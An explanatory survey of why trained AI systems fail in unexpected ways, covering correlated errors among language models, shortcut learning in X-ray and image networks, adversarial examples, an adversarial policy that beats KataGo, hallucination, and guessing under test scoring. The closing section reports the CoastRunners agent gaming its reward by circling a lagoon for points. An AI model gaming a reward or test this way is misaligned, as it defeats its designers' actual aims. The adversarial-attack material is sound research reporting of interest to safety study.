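GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. As the number of judges grows, this count approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would count as fewer than two. Two small judges that started from the same model and differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Copies that gave exactly the same answers would have a correlation of 1, and any number of them would count as one judge.

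The effective number measures how much evidence the votes contain, but a higher number doesn't always make the majority more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues mixed six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number rose to 3.8 because the weaker models made different mistakes. They also made more mistakes, so the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

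*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures.

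Some of this agreement comes from the tests themselves. A question may have one especially tempting wrong option, or the answer key may be wrong, in which case accurate models will all be marked wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for tempting options by using the other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong answer was. It gave 38 models questions from ten sets of tests, five times each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs of models whose ordinary writing was most alike in structure scored 0.17 on shared errors, and the least alike pairs scored 0.09. So some agreement remains after allowing for tempting options, though less than the raw percentages suggest. Mistakes in the answer key are harder to rule out. Hossain and colleagues showed that random mistakes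 made little difference, but they report this for their weaker judges, and a few bad labels matter more for models that are wrong only 8% of the time.

People's errors seem to overlap less than those of language models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The study cites a correlation of typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The people did not answer the same questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, though it is large.

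This undermines the common practice of polling several models and going with the majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the right answer. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven current systems 32 real patient cases, most with X-rays or scans. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture, so consulting all of them would not have revealed it. Doctors had picked these cases because they contained a trap, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how the systems would do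 with ordinary patients.

Kim and colleagues simulated what happens to job applicants when firms rank them with language models that make similar judgements. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, chance of getting no interviews. With language models, about 20% of applicants got none. Not all of that 20% is error, because some applicants suit a job better than others and good human recruiters would also agree with each other. Still, an applicant whom the models misjudge can't count on a fairer ranking at another firm.

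### Can training on examples secure an exact rule?

Arithmetic has exact rules, and so do tax law and insurance policies. György and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that the usual way of training cannot be relied on to produce a system that follows such rules without exception. Training lowers the average error on examples like those in the training data. They call for what the computer scientist Angluin named exact learning in the 1980s, which requires the right answer on every valid input. If error(*x*) is the error on input *x*, the two aims are:

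- statistical learning: make the average of error(*x*) small
- exact learning: make the largest error(*x*) zero

One example is comparing two numbers, A and B. The rules "A is at least as large as B" and "A is larger than B" give different answers only when the numbers are equal. Two random 20-digit binary numbers are equal in one of 2²⁰ cases, or about one in a million, so a learner with the wrong rule would score about 99.9999% on a random test.

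A short proof shows how many examples the learner needs. With fewer than 2¹⁹ random examples (about 524,000), the learner has less than a one-half chance of having seen even one tie. A learner that has seen no tie has the same information whichever rule is correct, so under at least one of the two rules it will be wrong at least half the time. Its overall chance of failure under that rule is at least a quarter. With 50 binary digits, the threshold rises to about 560 trillion examples. This holds for every learner, human or machine, that has only random examples to learn from.

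People can usually learn from a teacher, who can state the rule or show them a useful example, such as a pair of equal numbers. György and colleagues prove that for one simple kind of learner, there is always a set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples that teaches the rule exactly, where *d* is the number of binary digits in the input. For a pair of 20-digit binary numbers, *d* is 40, so 82 examples are enough instead of half a million. However, the set depends on both the rule and the learner, and it may be impractical to find for a large neural network.

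Training sometimes seems to find an exact rule, at least in small networks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers and worked out the algorithm it had learned, which they say they verified. They then copied the relevant weights into a new network, which used them for both addition and subtraction. The first network, however, could only add numbers of a fixed length.

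A more practical reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact if it can use tools that are. It can hand a multiplication to a calculator. It can also write a proof in a formal language and have a separate program check every line, so a bad guess wastes time but is never accepted as a proof. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses this kind of checking, and AlphaGeometry together reached the standard of a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have become much stronger at mathematics since. Human mathematicians also make mistakes, and they rely on written steps and on other people to check their work.

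György and colleagues answer that the translation then becomes the weak point. A person or model must turn a question in ordinary language into a formal one, and the checker can't detect a mistranslation. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that correctly translated 76% of problems that resembled its training data and 46% of those that didn't. Newer systems probably do better, but the objection applies to any question first asked in ordinary language, as most are.

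They also predict that new failures of the same kind will keep appearing as developers fix the old ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tested leading models on eligibility rules with exceptions to exceptions, gives some support for this. In the first round, the models' typical mistake was to refuse someone whom an exception should have let in. When the researchers repeated one set of 74 cases with GPT-5.4, the earlier failure was gone and the model got all 74 right. But on 20 harder cases, Claude Opus 4.7 failed two, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed one each. The numbers are small, and the researchers propose their own rule-checking program as the remedy.

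If an agency runs a million applications through copies of one model that is right 99.9% of the time, about a thousand people get the wrong decision, and they are likely to be in the same unusual position. The same error rate would be respectable in a human clerk, but a clerk handles a limited number of applications, and the next clerk may well read the exception correctly.

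## Why do trained networks rely on cues that people ignore?

Training that lowers an average error gives little weight to rare cases, so a network that classifies photographs can come to rely more on the background than on the object. Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using 1,000 photographs of each. Cows live mostly in fields and camels in deserts, so 980 of the cows stand on grass and 20 on sand, while 980 of the camels stand on sand and 20 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right for 1,960 of the 2,000 photographs, or 98%. Suppose also that the animal's shape gives the right answer only 96% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden.

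The loss does not depend on whether a person would use a cue, so a network minimises it by weighting each cue according to how well it predicts the label. For a cow on a beach, the shape favours "cow" by 24 to 1, but the sand favours "camel" by 49 to 1. If the two cues fail independently, the combined odds are about two to one in favour of "camel". A network that makes the best possible use of its training photographs therefore calls the cow a camel, yet it still gets 98% of new photographs from the same sources right. If half the photographs of each animal showed grass, the ground would not help predict the label and the network would have to rely on shape.

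Real networks also tend to learn whichever useful cue is easiest. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites research in which networks classified the same object differently in different surroundings.

### Which hospital took the X-ray?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut of this kind in medicine. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays counted as pneumonia, but at the NIH only 1.2% did. Their score is the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A formula that used only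 the name of the hospital scored 0.861 on the mixed Mount Sinai and NIH test, because most of the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai.

The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both Mount Sinai and NIH. It detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

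This showed that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, always with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on patients from those hospitals and 0.641 on patients from Indiana. Making the hospital a better cue had raised the network's score at the hospitals it was trained on and lowered its score in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are rough, but all four uneven training sets gave the same pattern.

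Taking the hospital into account can be reasonable, since a doctor on a ward with a lot of pneumonia is right to suspect it sooner. But a doctor who changes hospitals knows that the old rate no longer applies. The network had learned the rate and the signs of illness together, with nothing to indicate which would still hold in Indiana.

Developers can remove a shortcut if they know about it. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. The network did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. But finding the cue is difficult. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different makes of scanner, and that the emergency department's images were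 in inverted colours.

### Texture and shape

Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional networks, whose early layers detect small patterns in every part of the picture. Many researchers thought that later layers combined these into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs.

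A likely reason is that networks can classify ImageNet photographs without recognising whole shapes. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, included the right label in its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole collection in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the restricted network's score fell to 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape 81% of the time in the conflict test, with no change to its architecture.

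Later researchers found faults in the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, which favoured texture in the networks. They add that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have favoured shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that because the score is a ratio, a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

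Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away the fine texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy, so it did not depend heavily on texture. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. This suggests that it relied more on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear, than on texture. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% after the same shuffling. "Texture bias" may therefore be the wrong name, but the older networks did depend on small details much more than people do. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that some newer standard networks still lean towards texture in conflict tests, and that networks trained with language guidance do so less.

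### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give a wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these faint changes contain real information about what is in ordinary photographs. Many researchers had instead attributed adversarial examples to a defect, a sort of random gap in what the networks had learned.

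They define a feature *f* as any number that one can compute from an image *x*. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and features adjusted to average zero:

- a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero
- a useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when someone makes the most damaging small change to every image

Training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs in images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each image is 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. A useful but fragile feature might add half of these numbers and subtract the other half. Changing every number by just 1 in the right direction would shift the total by 3,072. Nobody would see the change in the image, but the shift could easily be larger than the usual difference in the total between cats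 and dogs.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten categories and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a wrong category they had chosen. They then relabelled each photograph with that category, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

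When the wrong labels were chosen at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, each category always received the same wrong label, so every dog was labelled, say, a cat. A network that used only what people can see would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but this one scored 43.7%. It must have learned the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in normal photographs, or learning them would not have helped on the test.

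This also helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools others, even those with different architectures. Networks that learn from similar photographs find the same fragile patterns, much as language models from different companies make the same mistakes. These patterns don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't directly use such patterns "adversarial bugs".

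### A losing position that Go programs did not see

A very strong system can still have a weakness that a person would quickly correct. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is stronger than the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo. This program got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The strategy worked even when KataGo took ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers learned it and convincingly beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

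A plausible explanation is that KataGo judged the safety of a group by signs that work for ordinary groups but not for rings. Rings are rare, and a program that trains by playing against itself has an opponent that misjudges them in the same way, so training does not correct the mistake.

KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers then trained their attacker further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from the new attacks too, and another retrained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, with KataGo searching 65,536 steps per move. The extra training helped, since the original attack had succeeded more often against the undefended program. But the new attacks used rings with different shapes inside them, which the researchers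 describe as easy for a person to handle. KataGo had learned to deal with many of the examples without learning the general rule that a ring can be captured like any other group.

### Counting the ears on a rabbit

Models that take in both images and text can take another shortcut by recognising the object and answering from what is usually true of it. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images. Each pair had a normal image and one with an altered part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models counted correctly in 91.6% of the normal images and 49.5% of the altered ones. People, who saw each image for a few seconds, got 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures are majority votes of 25 people, which somewhat overstates individual accuracy, but this can't account for the 48-point gap on altered images.

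On altered images, 77% of the models' wrong answers gave the normal number of parts. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the word had not triggered the mistake. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal was part of the cause. Warning the models that some images had been altered also raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Reasoning before answering raised it by an average of 3.8 points in the four models that could do so.

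Models do not always favour prior knowledge over the image. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models shown objects in the wrong colour reported the colour in the image 64 to 79% of the time. Larger models may also be less prone to the shortcut of answering from prior knowledge. *Chimera* (2025) found this for questions about diagrams, and in *CounterCount* accuracy on altered images rose with size in most families of models. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals correctly only about 2% of the time. The studies used different images, so comparing their results gives only weak evidence of progress.

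Some models also do well on vision tests without seeing the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six such tests without the pictures. The models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy and often described pictures that weren't there. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat both the leading models and human radiologists on new questions from the same collection.

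These percentages include lucky guesses and questions that the text does answer. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 medical questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, when guessing would give 20%. Replacing all the wrong options with irrelevant ones should make a question easier, but it lowered GPT-5's score without the images to 20%, apparently because the original set of options had contained clues. Much of the fault lies with the tests, since a model that can guess the answer without an image may still use the image when it has one.

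### Data, architecture or objective?

In both the hospital experiment and the one with repainted photographs, changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed changed the networks' behaviour. When Ilyas and colleagues, studying adversarial examples, filtered the fragile patterns out of the photographs, ordinary training produced a network that was much harder to fool. The data therefore explain a good deal about the networks' behaviour and which shortcuts are available to them.

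The training objective rewards networks for using any cue that helps, including cues that people ignore. Developers can change the objective so that the loss on each image is measured after the small change that most increases it, which makes fragile patterns much less useful. In *AI doesn’t ‘see’ the way that you do*, Robbins, Daggett and Hout favour adding people's judgements of similarity to the training, because a network trained only on labels need not learn how similar cats are to dogs or elephants.

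Architecture also matters, though it seems to matter less than training. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to training, such as blurring the pictures, increased reliance on shape more than changes to architecture did. But in their own tests, several compact networks depended heavily on local shape despite modern training.

People take shortcuts too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, note that animal psychologists and education researchers know of similar problems, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems. People may also share some of the networks' visual cues. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people images with adversarial changes that fooled many different networks. When people saw the images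 only briefly, the changes influenced what they thought they saw.

This suggests that people and networks differ partly because people can look again, which a network that processes an image once can't do. That can't explain all of the difference, because the people in the texture experiment had only 300 milliseconds and still nearly always chose the shape.

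## What unexpected behaviour comes from learning to predict text?

Like an image network, a language model will use any cue that lowers its loss. During pretraining, it lowers its loss by learning which words people are likely to write next. This makes the model fluent, but it can also bias the model towards a likely answer when the task calls for an unlikely one.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a way to predict mistakes. They suggest asking what problem a system developed to solve in order to foresee what it will do. Biologists often reason like this. Clark's nutcracker, which hides thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on hidden seeds. Adapting to an old problem can also leave defects. The human spine comes from a body plan for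 walking on four legs, which may be one reason people get back pain.

Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text. "Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the ones before it. McCoy and colleagues expected to find traces of it, which they call "embers", in quite different tasks.

### Why an unlikely answer is harder

The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Someone who knows the shift can undo it letter by letter, whether or not the message makes sense.

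McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to argue that it would make a difference to a language model:

P(decoding | code) ∝ P(code | decoding) × P(decoding)

The first factor on the right measures how well a decoding fits the coded text. The second measures how likely the decoding is as English. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every decoding except the correct one, so the second has no effect. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to slightly wrong decodings, and the second factor can then determine which decoding is most probable overall.

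Suppose a coded sentence ends with "a bridge of their bjy", where "bjy" decodes to "owl". Based on what the model has learned of the cipher, "owl" is 100 times more likely than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely as English. Together, these make the wrong word, "own", 10 times more likely. If the model had learned the cipher well enough to make "owl" 10,000 times more likely, "owl" would come out 10 times more likely overall. The less well a model has learned a task, the more its answers should shift towards ordinary English.

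These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to a similar but unlikely one, and encoded the result. When decoding the sentences, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the correct, unlikely one. Collaborating with "otters" became collaborating with "others", and a "beige responsibility" became a big responsibility. The researchers claim that a system trained on this problem should behave roughly as if it used Bayes' rule, not that it works through the rule internally.

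### Tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested the two models on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple procedure that always gives the right answer. To vary how likely the answer was, they started with sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled most of the words to get something even less likely. GPT-4's accuracy fell on every task in this table, although the procedure stayed the same.

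| Task | Ordinary sentences | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin, which moves a word's first consonants to the end and adds "ay" | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The researchers also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. When the messages were ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82% of those with letters shifted by 1 place, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It got less than 3% right with each of the other 22 shifts, including a shift of 2. A person who can shift letters by one place and by three can also shift them by two. The three shifts GPT-4 handled best occur most often in internet text, because a shift of 1 is the usual way to illustrate the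 cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

GPT-4's performance did not match frequency exactly. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the text sample the researchers counted, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents.

GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in text. The difficulty of reversing an order doesn't seem to explain this gap, because GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well into ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which are mentioned about equally often. The way words are split into tokens doesn't explain the results either, since both models could spell nearly all of 1,000 words that were single tokens.

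When GPT-4 could barely decode a cipher, its answers often had little to do with the message. It decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which is a very likely piece of English. It also decoded "decision" as "decryption", probably because the instructions had mentioned ciphers. A person new to ciphers would make many mistakes too, but they would look like miscounted letters. GPT-4's mistakes are closer to the ones people make when they read the word they expect and overlook a misprint.

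GPT-4 had to answer most of these questions immediately, without writing out the steps, so the scores are a poor measure of the best it could have done. The claim is only that some questions are harder for a model than others that look equally hard to a person. The experiments varied the questions but not the training, so they don't confirm that learning to predict text caused the mistakes.

### Does training to reason remove the effect?

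OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is a rough test of whether training a model differently changes its mistakes. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on an early version of o1. It was much better than GPT-4 at decoding the cipher, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% on the most likely sentences to 47% on the least likely.

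The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared in o1. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1 scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters. Some of the gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

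McCoy and colleagues also counted the tokens o1 used while reasoning, a number OpenAI reports even though it hides the reasoning. o1 used more tokens when the answer was unlikely, and far more on the second-letter task than on the first-letter task, though it got nearly every answer right on both. A user who saw only the answers wouldn't notice that the second-letter task was harder for the model.

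This fits the idea that each kind of training affects a model's behaviour in its own way. But o1 probably differed from GPT-4 in many ways besides its training in reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. o1 is also an old model by now. A current system can write a short program to decode the message, a remedy that McCoy and colleagues suggested.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) later tested the same cipher with written strategies that it generated and added to the prompt. This helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the strategies explained what to do when the count runs past "z". With a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved but GPT-4o got worse.

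Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure a model's preferences when the input gives no evidence for any answer. They showed three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters don't favour any of the 26 possible shifts (counting zero), so a model without preferences would give each a probability of about 4%. All three models had clear favourites. One of Google's Gemma models strongly preferred a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues think may reflect Caesar's shift of 3. Meta's Llama model spread its guesses more widely and gave more weight to large shifts. So two models that both learned from internet text can still err in different directions when they are unsure.

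### Familiar puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet

Changing a familiar task slightly is a good way to test whether a model has learned the rule or only its usual form. McCoy and colleagues cite another team's experiments, in which models did worse when they had to work out what a Python program would do if the language numbered list items from 1 instead of the usual 0.

Researchers have argued longest over letter puzzles. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves on by one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved such puzzles about as well as university students. But the alphabet appears in its normal order all over the internet, so Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with reordered alphabets, which they showed to the people and the models. If the new alphabet starts q t m w f z, and q t m w changes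 to q t m f, then t m w f should change to t m w z. People still did well, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply.

Stevenson and colleagues compared children, adults and language models on puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The children and adults easily applied the rule to the unfamiliar sequences, but the models did not. This is stronger evidence of a difference in learning than the cipher results, because people faced the same change and coped with it.

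Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also test counting, which language models of that time did badly. To find the letter after "f" in a strange alphabet, a model has to keep track of positions in a list. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. The researchers concluded that it had understood the analogy even when it got the puzzles wrong.

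This is a fair objection to the claim that the models could not reason by analogy. Users may still find the failure surprising, since a child who can find the next letter in one alphabet needs no special help with another. The models also date from before written reasoning became standard. Newer ones can list the positions before they answer, so the gap has probably narrowed.

### Why models invent facts

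Language models also make false statements that sound right, which researchers call hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research containing cases that a model had made up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

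OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short account of the research, explains how hallucinations can start in pretraining. A model rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows recurring patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The article compares this to labelling photographs of pets with their birthdays. A network can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training on other pets' photographs will teach it when a new pet was born.

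Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a pretrained model should get such facts wrong, using a method that goes back to Turing and is based on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are the only one for that person. Removing one mention at random would have a 20% chance of leaving the text without that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of new birthday mentions would be for people whose birthdays the text never gives. The model may well have memorised many of the 200 single mentions, but their number still indicates how much is missing from the text.

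For the missing birthdays, the model has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing correctly. It could avoid mistakes by writing "I don't know", but people who write about someone's birthday usually give the date. Pretraining rewards the model for giving a date about as often as people do, whether or not it has the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model's probabilities match the text in this sense, its error rate on such facts will be at least about 20% in this example, apart from small corrections. The model rarely makes mistakes about facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday.

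They also prove a more general result. It concerns a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the model accepts or rejects each one based on the probability it assigns to it. When the model writes freely, its rate of false statements will be at least about twice its error rate on this test, again with small corrections. So a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements should produce false ones at least about 20% of the time. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

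### Why later training doesn't stop the guessing

A finished chatbot doesn't have to invent facts, because developers can train it to say when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do this, because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine scored answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

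OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, show what this scoring hides:

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |

The older o4-mini ranks first by number of right answers. It attempted 51 more questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. If a model lost a point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51. A model that declined every question would score zero and beat both. That ranking is reasonable if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

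Kalai and colleagues propose that every test's instructions should state how confident a model must be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 90% the penalty is 9 points, so a model with 80% confidence in its answer would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, and "I don't know" is the better response. With 95% confidence it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. The researchers want the main tests to use this rule, because a separate test for hallucination has little influence if all the others reward guessing.

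The case for this second part of the explanation is weaker than the proof about pretraining. It rests on an argument about incentives and a count of tests, not on a comparison of models trained under different scoring rules. OpenAI, where most of the researchers work, also decides what to reward when it trains its models, whatever the public tests reward. Still, the SimpleQA figures show that a developer can greatly reduce false answers while losing few correct ones.

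Reasoning may help a model detect when it lacks an answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* found that the company's o1 models declined to answer more often than its GPT-4o models, and suggested reasoning as the explanation. But o4-mini also reasons before it answers, and it hardly ever declined, so reasoning is not enough. A search engine is not enough either, because the same scoring rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

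People invent answers too. Students bluff in exams for the same reason that models guess on tests, and some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, took off marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. But exams are a small part of a person's education, and Kalai and colleagues point out that someone who makes up birthdays in ordinary life will soon be embarrassed.

When a pretrained model states something false, it is perhaps doing something close to what neurologists call confabulation. People with certain memory disorders fill gaps in their memory with false memories, which they believe. Most people are usually aware of such gaps, and if someone asks them for a stranger's birthday, they know at once that they never learned it. Models also have some information about whether their answers are right. After pretraining, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely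 matched its accuracy, though less closely after reinforcement learning. Researchers can also partly predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. A model can therefore state a false date as fluently as a true one even when its internal activity differs between the two.

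## What unexpected behaviour comes from learning by reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system on something developers can measure, which is rarely quite the same as what they want. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" has a similar weakness, because it measures right answers although its designers also want honest ones.

The designer starts with an aim, such as a boat that wins races. A training program can't calculate whether a boat is racing well in every sense a person would care about, so the designer picks a stand-in it can calculate, such as points. Training then searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns points, and the aim affects this search only through the points.

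OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example. Most people who play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used these points as the reward, assuming they would reflect the aim of finishing. Their agent (a system that chooses actions) found an isolated lagoon, where it drove in circles and timed its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

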